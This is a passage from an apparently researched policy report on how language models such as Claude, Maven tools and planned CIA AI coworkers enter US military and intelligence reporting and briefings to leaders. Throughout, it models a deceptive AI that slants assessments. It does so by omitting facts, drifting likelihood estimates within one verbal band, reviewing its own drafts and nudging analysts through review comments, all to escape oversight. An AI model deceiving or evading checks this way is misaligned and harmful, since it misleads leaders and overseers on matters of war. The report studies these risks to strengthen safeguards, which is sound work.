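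The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced punishments for the company at the end of February. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk", effective immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon also ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

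In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled against the blacklisting, though the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a second case under a different law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Removing the model took about seven months. Claude tools supported American operations in the war with Iran and stayed in use after the blacklisting, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies and Maven had switched months earlier. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

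This slow removal weakens Anthropic's argument that a few clear detections would be enough to stop a deceptive model. The president and the defence secretary both wanted a model gone, and removing it still took months. But they objected to contract terms, and would presumably have moved faster if they had caught the model lying about Iran. Even then, commanders in the middle of a war might have hesitated to give up a tool their staff used every day.

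Removing a model also doesn't delete what it wrote. Its summaries may remain in files that later analysts and models read, so a slant could outlast the model that introduced it.

### Whether several vendors reduce the risk

Maven users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked recent versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. They show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to build prototypes for uses including military intelligence. One of the contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks.

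Suppose each company's model has a 1% chance of a hidden slant about a particular adversary, independently of the others. If the military uses only one model, there is a 1% chance that every report the model handles is slanted. If the military divides the work equally among three, the chance that at least one is slanted rises to about 3%, but each model handles only a third of the reports. The chance that all three are slanted is one in a million.

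Using several vendors therefore makes a limited problem more likely and a total one much less likely. That is a good trade if the work is mixed, but a bad one if the slanted model handles the reports that shape the leadership's view. Michael said that the models have different strengths depending on the mission. If officers settle on one model for missile forces and another for logistics, they will still rely on a single model for the subject that matters most.

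Analysts would get much better protection by giving the same sources to two models and investigating any differences between the summaries. That takes twice as much computing power, which the Pentagon already lacks. Michael's main argument for several vendors was that the leading model changes every month or even every week, and another official mentioned the danger of depending on one supplier. Those are sensible reasons to buy several models, but the Pentagon could act on both without ever comparing the models' answers.

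The models are also less independent than assumed. Companies train them on much of the same public text, so they may share some unintentional errors. An adversary could plant false documents where they would reach all the models. The same Palantir software also selects what every model inside Maven reads. Even a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw would be 5,000 times the chance of three models being slanted independently.

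Allies could run into the same problem. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported in November that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. If Polish and American officers use the same system and reach the same conclusion about Russia, their leaders may take the agreement as confirmation. Western governments made a similar mistake about Iraq when they shared reports without naming the sources.

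### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. This report considers the strike only to ask whether anyone checked stored information before acting on it.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error for the strike. They say the compound was probably on a list of targets the United States had built up over decades. According to them, analysts missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the targeting database, and officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images. Reviewers should have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt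 it.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the old information survived. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Officials later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times found that the imagery they used was seven years old.

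The other account is that reliance on AI contributed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, but it isn't known whether the school was one of them. Palantir has denied there is any evidence against its software, and Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

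The evidence for human error is stronger because it identifies a particular note and explains why that note never reached the target database. But it mainly explains where the false entry came from, and reliance on AI could still help explain why nobody caught it, if the system produced targets faster than people could examine them. No public evidence settles this. It is also unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

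Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error, since it can compare images and search public information much faster than people can. That is true only if someone connects it to those sources and asks it to check them. A model that read only the target database would have found a naval facility listed there and repeated the mistake.

The speed of the campaign made checking targets harder, though not impossible. Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a fresh check of each target took one person two hours, 250 people could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. The military could have done much of this work before the war, because many of the targets had been on its lists for years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for not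 verifying its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a dying career, and said he could already barely find people for it in 2017.

The repeated reviews of the building may have added as little information as Curveball's repeated reports, if each reviewer consulted the same old record. A deceptive model that could read both the target database and the 2019 note could exploit this without inventing anything, by citing the database and leaving out the note. Investigators would find an ordinary outdated record and might never suspect the model.

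Minab is weaker evidence about how leaders form a view of an adversary. One building among thousands gets little attention, whereas a report that a rival is preparing for war should draw scrutiny from analysts at several agencies. But analysts judging such a report quickly will depend on thousands of small stored facts, such as where a unit is normally based, and they can't recheck them all in one night.

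### What is known about China and Russia

Much less is public about comparable Chinese systems, and most of it is old. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a chatbot based on Meta's Llama model, for gathering and processing intelligence. ChatBIT was a research project, and nothing public shows that commanders came to depend on it. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged from patents, procurement records and similar documents that the Chinese military had very likely adapted several language models for intelligence work. Such documents are decent evidence of what the military wants to buy, but weak evidence of how many people use these systems or who reads the results.

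Even less is known about Russia. Its National Defence Management Centre in Moscow collects information from across the armed forces for senior leaders, so it would be a natural place for a system like Maven. No good public evidence shows whether a language model filters or writes any of the centre's reports.

Grading China or Russia on the five conditions would be guesswork. The lack of evidence is not reassuring, because Biddle needed a lawsuit to get the American contracts and nobody could easily sue for such records in Beijing or Moscow. If a model gained too much influence over what Chinese or Russian leaders believe about the United States, outsiders would probably be slow to find out.

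### The position these systems hold

Officials and reporters have documented that Maven combines several kinds of intelligence, that a language model summarizes documents for it, and that more than 100,000 people use it. They have not documented that one model can search all of that intelligence, which is only an inference. Maven therefore gets a partial grade for data access, though its actual access could be full.

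The grades for persistence are based on documented use over many months and across many commands, not on stored memory. The claim that a slant would accumulate over those months is an inference, and the change of vendors in 2026 would have interrupted any slant specific to Claude.

| Condition | Maven | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Partial, possibly full: it combines several kinds of intelligence, but the model's own access is unclear | Absent: users supply unclassified material |
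| Persistence across tasks | Full: many commands have used it for months | Full: about 500,000 people use AI nearly every day |
| Authorship of finished products | Absent: the language model mainly summarizes | Partial: staff use it to draft reports |
| No independent corroboration | Partial: people review the output, but may rely on the same stored records | Unclear: no public data show how users check it |
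| Closeness to top-level briefings | Partial: commanders use it, and its output probably feeds reports to senior officials | Absent: it mostly does office work |

The partial grade for Maven's closeness to briefings is also an inference, since no public document shows a sentence from Maven reaching the president. GenAI.mil's grades could change soon. If the Pentagon puts the same chatbots on its top-secret network, as Mazol said it would, analysts could give them classified reports from several agencies. Its grade for data access could then rise from absent to full without any change in the models.

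## The CIA's machine-written report and its planned AI "coworkers"

The language model in Maven mainly summarizes documents that people then use in their own work. The CIA is giving AI a larger part in the writing. On 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described the machine-written report and the planned AI coworkers. The coworkers will help draft key judgements, the few sentences at the top of an intelligence product that give its main conclusions and may be all that a busy official reads.

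### What Ellis disclosed

Ellis was speaking at a summit run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants the agencies to adopt AI quickly. According to Defense One, the coworkers will be part of the agency's analysis software and will also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects them to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

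Accounts of the first report conflict. Semafor described it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, summarizing a Politico story, called it "fully autonomous". But the host's own account, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called it "AI-assisted". Semafor and Defense One both paraphrase Ellis, so it is hard to tell which wording is closest to his. SCSP had no obvious reason to play down the achievement, which is some reason to take "assisted" seriously, but the word may just be loose. Even if no one helped write the report, someone presumably chose the question and gave the model its material.

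The CIA hasn't disclosed what the report was about, which sources or model it used, who read it, or whether anyone reviewed it. The report may not have been finished intelligence, because intelligence officers also use "report" for a write-up of what a single source said, which is raw intelligence. An AI that put a recruited source's notes into a standard form would matter much less than one that judged whether a rival meant to attack.

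The report may never have left the agency. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the same summit that analysts should be able to experiment widely with AI without exposing policymakers to its unrefined output. There is no public evidence of whether the CIA followed his advice with this report.

Analysts already read a lot of machine-written text. The CIA's OSIRIS tool uses language models to summarize large amounts of public information and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The AI coworkers would also put machine-written text into what analysts write.

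### The geospatial agency's labelled products

NGA, the satellite imagery and mapping agency, has been more open about its machine-made products. According to Breaking Defense, their label carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence) and a matrix showing which steps a machine performed, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Whitworth, the agency's director, suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. NGA would not release the template or its full text.

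Software generates the label too, using information about each product, so the label is only as accurate as that information. This probably works well when a fixed program processes every image the same way. It would work less well for a CIA analyst who pasted in two sentences from a chatbot and rewrote a third, because the software might have no record of the chatbot's use.

NGA's products also tend to make claims that are easier to check. If one reports twelve vehicles at a base, an analyst can open the image and count them, though no image can show why they were there. NGA seems to have gone further than the CIA in letting machines write, but mostly on questions where people can find the mistakes.

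### Why drafting key judgements matters more than editing

Suppose analysts have three facts about a rival's missile unit. Twelve launchers left their base on Tuesday. The unit holds an exercise every autumn, which usually starts two weeks later in the year. Its commander has cancelled all leave until the end of the month.

A calm draft might read: "The unit has likely begun its annual exercise two weeks early. Twelve launchers left their base on Tuesday, and the commander has cancelled leave. Preparation for an attack is unlikely."

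An alarming draft might read: "Twelve missile launchers left their base on Tuesday, two weeks before the unit's usual exercise. The commander has cancelled all leave. The unit may be preparing for an attack."

Both drafts contain all three facts, and an analyst who thought there was a 25% chance of an attack could honestly sign either. Yet a president would probably move on to the next item after reading the first, but might call a meeting after reading the second.

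The wording of likelihood accounts for part of the difference. On the standard scale that US intelligence agencies use, "unlikely" means a probability of 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. A model could therefore raise its estimate of an attack from 22% to 44% without changing a word, while a rise from 54% to 56% would change "roughly even chance" to "likely". "May" isn't on the scale, so a careful reviewer should send the alarming draft back. The model could then write that an attack is "unlikely" and still put the frightening facts first.

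Omissions from the draft can matter more. Suppose this commander cancels leave before nine exercises in ten, and would certainly cancel it before an attack. A reader who starts out thinking an attack is 5% likely should raise that estimate only to about 5.5% on learning that leave has been cancelled. If the draft omits the commander's habit, the reader may assume that commanders cancel leave before only one exercise in ten, and would then raise the estimate to about 34%.

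Editing also gives a model some of this power, but an analyst who wrote the original can compare the two versions. When the model writes the first draft, the analyst has no original to compare it with and may never think of the calm version.

An expert who has followed the unit for ten years would probably notice that the commander's habit was missing. The danger is greater when the analyst is new or the crisis is somewhere unfamiliar. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, argues that most get little training in what AI output represents or how to evaluate it. Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US government's National Intelligence University, worries that AI will also reduce the discussions with mentors through which junior analysts learn judgement. If she is right, the agencies could end up with fewer experts who would catch a slanted draft.

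### The rules on finished intelligence

After the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring finished intelligence to be objective, draw on all available sources and follow proper analytic methods. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, turned these requirements into standards in 2007. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved them again in 2015 and in June 2023, well before the CIA announced its AI coworkers.

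The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. ODNI's *ICD 203* lists factors they may need to consider when assessing a source, including its motivation, its possible bias and whether someone is trying to deceive them. These factors are worth considering for an AI model too, but the directive applies them to sources, not to the person or AI model that writes the text.

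McMahon (2024), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether AI could meet these standards and urged ODNI to update the directive to make clear who is responsible for the analysis. If an analyst approves a judgement that a model wrote, and officials later ask why it left out the commander's habit, the analyst may not know.

Some existing standards would still make a slant harder to maintain. Under these standards, analysts should, where appropriate, name developments that would change their uncertainty. In the example, they could write that the launchers' return by the end of the month would point to an exercise. If the launchers did return and the model's next draft was just as alarming, a reader would have reason to question the draft.

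Analysts must also explain any change from judgements in earlier products. This makes a sudden reversal easy to notice but may miss a gradual one. A model could raise its estimate from 22% to 44% over six months and still write "unlikely" each time, so its judgement would appear unchanged.

Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reporting behind their products, and Directive 203 strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most to the key judgements. Citations are a good defence against invented facts, as long as the reviewer opens the original source and not a copy that an AI agent saved. They do little to guard against omission, because they list only the reports an analyst used.

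Disagreement between agencies is another safeguard. Before the agencies issue a joint estimate, each can comment on the draft and record its dissent. In the October 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the majority's view of Iraq's nuclear programme. A dissenter with separate sources and methods could likewise challenge a slanted CIA draft. This protection weakens if both agencies use the same model, as it would if they relied on any other shared source. The CIA can also issue some products without getting every other agency to agree.

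### Whether readers would know that AI wrote it

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security that banned agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output without adequately warning readers. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* lists the White House framework, but it is unclear whether the ban still applies under the Trump administration. Even if it does, the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a judgement that an AI coworker drafted and an analyst approved would probably need no warning.

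In December 2024, ODNI set a standard for how agencies cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. These citations help readers tell whether a fact came from an AI service, but they wouldn't necessarily show that AI chose the facts or wrote the conclusion.

ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on managing AI signed in January 2025, describes a council where the agencies' chief AI officers discuss governance and risk. A separate law requires the director of national intelligence to keep AI policies up to date, including rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. Good records could help investigators work out afterwards what a model had done, but they wouldn't help a president at the time of reading the judgement.

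No public rule clearly requires every agency to label judgements that AI drafted and a person approved. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that recent guidelines did not directly specify how much human involvement the use of AI tools would require.

Even if every agency used a label, readers would probably stop noticing it once most products carried it. Pfaff recommends a more informative disclosure that separates the AI's contributions from the analyst's and describes the prompts used. This would be most useful to reviewers, who could see if an analyst had asked for "signs of attack preparation" when a more neutral question was available.

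### When the same model drafts and checks

Ellis said that the coworkers would also compare drafts with tradecraft standards. A model could be very good at part of this job, such as checking that every claim has a citation and every judgement uses an approved term for likelihood. It could also flag sentences that combine a likelihood with a confidence level, which Directive 203 forbids because readers confuse the two. These checks are tedious, and human reviewers presumably miss some errors when they are tired.

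But a slanted draft can follow every rule about form. To find the missing information about the commander's habit, a checker would have to search the sources again for what the draft should have included. A model that overlooked the information when drafting may overlook it again when checking, for the same reason.

Suppose 20 drafts in every 1,000 contain a serious slant. If a separate reviewer catches 80% of them, 4 get through. If the model that wrote the drafts also reviews them and catches only 20%, 16 get through. If that model slanted them on purpose and so flags none, all 20 get through.

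The analyst then has to catch the rest, and the model's approval may make the analyst less likely to do so. If an analyst working alone would catch half of the 20 deliberately slanted drafts, ten would reach readers. If the analyst relaxes after seeing that a draft has passed the standards check and catches only a quarter, 15 would reach readers, five more than with no check at all.

A deceptive model could also skew drafts that people wrote when it checks them. Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives, so the model could always ask for another one. It might tell every analyst with a calm draft to say more about a possible attack, and approve alarming drafts without comment. Each suggestion would be reasonable, and no single analyst would see the pattern. A manager who thought to compare the model's comments across a few hundred drafts could find it, but only if the agency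 had kept the comments.

A different company's model could do the checking. Ellis wants several vendors, but his stated reason was that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. The agency could buy from several companies and still have each model check its own work. There is no public account of how the CIA will divide the tasks.

Teams of agents would make this choice more important. One agent might search for sources while another drafts the judgement and a third checks it, leaving the officer to approve the result. An officer managing ten agents that each finish five drafts a day would have less than ten minutes per draft in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to read a draft but rarely enough to go back to its sources. If all ten agents run on the same model, the officer may be the only independent check.

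### How much risk to accept

The CIA's leaders have decided to move quickly. In a speech on 30 June 2026, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free. He also said that good intelligence would always need good judgement, and that only people could decide which path to follow.

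Ratcliffe is right that waiting has risks, and his audience included technology suppliers, so he had some reason to sound eager. But correcting course works only if the agency can see that it has gone wrong. Users will notice within days if a translation tool fails, but a model that slightly exaggerates a rival's hostility may produce no visible failure for years. The American agencies took about four years to withdraw Curveball's reports, even though they had been warned about him repeatedly.

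Ratcliffe also said that buying a new piece of technology used to take up to 24 months on average, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. The target covers all kinds of technology, and he didn't say in the speech how much of the time saved comes from shorter security checks. Faster buying would help the agency replace a bad model, but it might also leave less time to look for behaviour that a rival had planted in one.

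Writers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* disagree about what should come first. In June 2026, Pfaff argued that current rules don't cover basic matters, such as how to validate a machine-generated judgement or audit an AI's influence. She wants agencies to keep audit logs, combine several models with human judgement, and strengthen methods such as devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the main conclusion.

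One of Pfaff's concerns is that AI will push analysts towards the most common interpretation. With an honest model, this might reduce false alarms about an adversary that most analysts consider cautious. But if most analysts already expect an attack, it would make that expectation harder to challenge. Pfaff's argument is plausible, but she doesn't measure how often any of these effects occur.

In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also published in the journal, former senior CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier argues for faster change. He thinks generative AI is increasing the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands, and he proposes new investments and policies to bring that about. He warns that without change, the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

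His warning matters for deception as well as efficiency. If the agencies are too slow, officials may take their questions to a commercial chatbot and read its answers without an analyst's review, citation rules or dissent from other agencies. A cautious agency could therefore make its own reports safer and still leave its leaders more exposed to deception. This is a good reason to give analysts AI tools soon, but a weaker reason to let those tools draft the key judgements, since an agency could gain much of the speed by using them to translate, search and sort.

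Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues in the same journal that systems which reward speed and easily readable work can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. The paper, *Judgment Under Tempo*, adds that these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If so, an agency that counts its mistakes each month could conclude that its new tools are working well while its analysts are getting worse at catching a slant.

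The Cipher Brief has published a more radical proposal to replace the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with continuous analysis, and to express judgements as numerical probabilities. Readers could then see a probability rise from 22% to 44%, which they would miss if both were reported as "unlikely". An agency could also score a model's forecasts, at least when events show whether they were right. But continuous updates could remove the point where a person stops to approve a finished judgement.

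### The position these tools hold

The CIA's first machine-written report gets a full grade for authorship if it was finished intelligence and no person wrote any of it. It gets a partial grade if people helped write it. If it was only a write-up of a single source's account, it is hardly evidence about finished products. It gets no grade for corroboration because nobody outside the government knows whether anyone checked it.

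The grades for the coworkers describe Ellis's plan and not a system known to be in full use.

| Condition | Planned CIA coworkers | NGA's machine-generated products |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Partial: probably much of one agency's material | Partial: mainly imagery and maps |
| Persistence across tasks | Partial: daily use, but within one agency | Partial: routine products from one agency |
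| Authorship of finished products | Partial: the model drafts key judgements and people review them | Full: some products have no human author |
| No independent corroboration | Partial: analysts may check drafts with the tool that wrote them | Unclear: some products may go out unchecked, but people can reopen the image |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Partial: CIA analysis feeds briefings for senior officials | Partial, possibly full: Whitworth counted the president among the readers |

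The coworkers' grade for corroboration depends on how analysts use them. If analysts read the original sources and form a view before they open the model's draft, the grade falls to absent. If they approve drafts mainly because the standards check found no problems, the grade comes close to full. The software could be the same either way, so an outsider couldn't tell which was happening from the CIA's description of its tools.

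The grade for data access could also rise. Ratcliffe said the CIA was standardizing its data and getting better at combining its holdings. That would help honest analysts find the report about the commander's habit, but it would also help a deceptive model identify the reports it needed to leave out.

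## The President's Daily Brief and leaders who consult chatbots themselves

AI output can reach a leader through the intelligence that agencies prepare, which in the United States means above all the President's Daily Brief, or directly from a chatbot that the leader consults. Several people check whatever goes into the brief, but no one is required to check a chatbot's answers to a leader.

### How the brief is made

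Beth Sanner ran the brief for two years and then presented it to President Trump during his first term. In a May 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, she compared it to a classified newspaper. Most intelligence agencies contribute at some point, but CIA analysts write most of the text. Briefers take it every day to a couple of dozen senior officials, including the vice president and the national security adviser.

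ODNI is responsible for the brief, but for years the CIA supplied the editors, the graphics staff and the technical support. Sanner also wanted the brief's staff to ask the national intelligence officers, the agencies' senior specialists on particular regions and subjects, whether another agency's dissent was valid and whether a conclusion was consistent with earlier ones. A slanted draft would therefore have to get past the analyst who signed it, the editors and possibly one of these specialists.

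The model's text would then have to reach the president through the briefer. Sanner said that Trump didn't read the brief in his first term. He took oral briefings two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour each, and she combined items from several agencies into connected stories. The president might therefore never hear a sentence that a model had written in the brief, though it might still influence what the briefer believed.

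Politico reported that Trump received only 12 of these briefings in the first 100 days of his second term. A false item that appeared in the brief on one random day in that period would have had about a 12% chance of falling on a day he was briefed. If it had appeared on ten random days, the chance of at least one match would have been about 72%. So the less often a leader takes briefings, the more often a deceptive model has to repeat a false item to reach them, which gives other readers more chances to notice it.

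This matters less for an urgent warning. Sanner assumed that one of the West Wing officials who got the brief every day would walk in and tell the president about anything urgent. A false report of an imminent attack could therefore reach him within minutes, through an aide he trusted.

### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, moved the brief's staff from CIA headquarters to ODNI, which gave her more direct control, PBS reported. Sanner thought the move would cause mistakes but didn't think anyone who wanted to slant the brief needed it. A director could tell the briefer to leave something out, or disagree aloud after the briefer finished.

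The administration also cut the number of people who could read the brief, partly because of leaks in Trump's first term, according to Lillis, Atwood and Cohen of CNN. This protects secrets but leaves fewer readers who might notice that an item looks wrong.

Gabbard left ODNI in June 2026. Her acting successor, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff reduction in July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It isn't clear how many of the brief's own staff lost their jobs. Jay Clayton took over in August and wants to return ODNI to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*). He also scrapped a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the brief into a private dining room.

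Disputes between agencies may have weakened the checks more than the move did. Reuters reported that the CIA had stopped contributing to some ODNI assessments, including some on the war with Iran. In November, eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter told Banco and Landay (2026) that intelligence sharing across the government had slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped (*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*). An analyst who never receives another agency's intercepts can't use them to challenge a slanted draft, though the same barriers would limit what a deceptive model could access.

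Reviewers may also be less willing to object. A former briefer to the vice president writes in Lawfare that in 2025 the administration publicly fired senior officers and revoked clearances over dissent. An editor who noticed a slant against a country the president already distrusted might decide that pointing it out wasn't worth the risk.

### Whether AI helps to write it

No official statement or published reporting shows whether AI helps to prepare the brief. The closest is a general remark from 2025 in the Associated Press' *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*, where Gabbard said that AI let intelligence professionals concentrate on "the things that only they can do". She didn't say that this included writing for the president.

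The tools available to the brief's writers suggest that AI has some influence on it. Unless the CIA makes an exception for the brief, some articles probably already rely on an AI summary or translation. Once the agency's planned AI coworkers are in general use, a model may write the first drafts of some of the brief's sentences. NGA's director also seems to expect some machine-made products to reach the president.

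But the CIA could easily make an exception for the brief. It is short, its readers are powerful, and an embarrassing mistake would be harmful, so its editors have good reasons to be stricter than the rest of the agency.

### How British officials reacted to AI-based intelligence

The best study of how senior officials respond to this kind of material is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute. Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed or ran focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and then put 16 senior officials through a simulated crisis about election security. The officials received intelligence that supposedly came from an AI system for classifying data.

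They questioned the model's output much more closely than they would have other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could explain, and they asked for corroboration from sources that didn't involve AI. They thought its output was useful for deciding what to investigate, but not enough by itself to justify high-stakes action.

The officials also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain why they had happened. A deceptive model would therefore convince them more easily that launchers had left a base than that the rival meant to attack. This offers only limited protection, because leaders who believed the launchers had left could infer on their own that an attack was coming.

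These results come from one exercise, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. The imaginary system was also a classifier, so it couldn't argue for its conclusions as a chatbot could. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as they get used to AI, so officials might be less sceptical if the exercise were repeated today.

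The study made six recommendations:

- guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty, and when to tell decision-makers that AI was involved
- plain language in the final product, with technical detail available on request
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic training for decision-makers and their staff
- short optional briefings by experts before high-stakes decisions
- a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence

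Hughes and colleagues also propose simplifying the technical detail. Analysts would start with measures such as a model's error rates, reduce them to its accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine those into a single confidence rating. The rating would influence how certain the final assessment sounded.

This would help with an unreliable model but could make a deceptive one more persuasive. Suppose a model handles 10,000 reports a year and slants 50 of them, all about one adversary. Even if the agency eventually discovered every slanted report, the model's accuracy would be 99.5%, and its reports on that adversary would carry the same excellent confidence rating as the rest. A separate rating for each subject would help if someone could find out the truth about that adversary. The study excluded deliberate tampering with AI systems.

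Public information doesn't show how many of the recommendations Britain has adopted. American policy has focused more on adopting AI. In March 2026 ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the agencies' use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). A bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has a section on clearly labeling AI output, but it covers output used to choose military targets, not to brief leaders. Another section calls for research on AI and inadvertent escalation.

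### Leaders who ask a chatbot

Some leaders already use chatbots without going through their officials. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often asked ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. His spokesman said Kristersson didn't give the chatbots sensitive information.

Earlier that year New Scientist used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, the top US Army officer in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become close and he was exploring how it could help him make better decisions.

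There is no public evidence that any of the three asked a chatbot what an adversary intended. Their questions seem to have been fairly harmless, and only Kristersson was among the few people who decide on war and peace in his country. The cases do show that a leader can consult a chatbot that no agency has approved, bought or even known about.

A public chatbot could affect how a leader interprets a missile dispersal, even though it has no secret intelligence and would be badly placed to invent one. Suppose a prime minister reads in an official report that a rival's launchers have left their base, and asks a chatbot whether countries usually do this before attacking. The chatbot could truthfully describe four surprise attacks that began this way and omit forty exercises that began the same way. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on their own theories of how states behave, and a chatbot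 can influence those theories using only public history.

The order in which a leader consults a chatbot and reads the official assessment may also matter. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report of an imminent attack could keep influencing decision-makers after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower. A leader who asks a chatbot first and reads the assessment later would be more exposed to this than one who, like Kristersson, wants a second opinion.

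Aides who use chatbots probably create a larger version of the same problem. A leader who never opens a chatbot may still read a memo from an adviser who did. The adviser might catch an obvious mistake but would rarely have the analysts' sources, and the leader might not know that AI was involved.

### Whether leaders listen

A president could read a model's output without being influenced by it. Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill describe in *Missing Intelligence*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, how little leaders may care about intelligence. Weeks before the war with Iran, the CIA reportedly assessed that hardliners could replace the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, if he died. American officials thought Israeli plans to topple the regime were unrealistic, and the CIA's director reportedly called regime change farcical. Lomas and Savill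 argue that Trump followed his instincts and attacked anyway.

Much of this evidence comes from leaks, and officials have an obvious motive to leak the warnings that turned out to be right. Sanner also gave a more encouraging account, saying that Trump never got upset with her for disagreeing with him, though she was describing his first term.

Even if the account is accurate, the same commentary includes an exception. Shortly before the war, the CIA reportedly found out where Khamenei was, and this was decisive in the choice to strike immediately. The president seems to have ignored the agency's judgement about how Iran would respond but acted on its claim about Khamenei's location. That fits the difference between a view of an adversary and a belief about an event. It also matters that the warnings were unwelcome, while the location was what a president considering an attack wanted to know.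 The case is good evidence that a model would struggle to talk a leader out of a strong belief. It is much weaker evidence that a model couldn't reinforce one, as the confident pre-war briefs on Iraq may have done.

One reply to the objection is that a leader who distrusts the agencies might trust a chatbot more. In the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI*, insiders said Trump had long privately despised ODNI, and a former aide described his whole career as a fight against the "deep state". A chatbot isn't part of that bureaucracy and has no obvious career to protect. Research described by Cambridge Judge Business School offers some indirect evidence from outside government. It found that when experts presented AI-based pictures of the future directly to laypeople, the future looked so certain that they no longer saw a need for the experts.

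But leaders who distrust officials won't necessarily trust AI. The British officials were more sceptical of AI than of their usual sources, though they presumably already trusted their agencies. Leaders may also distrust a model because of who made it, and Trump banned one company's models from the government over a dispute about contract terms. A president who ignores the CIA because he prefers his own instincts might ignore a chatbot for the same reason.

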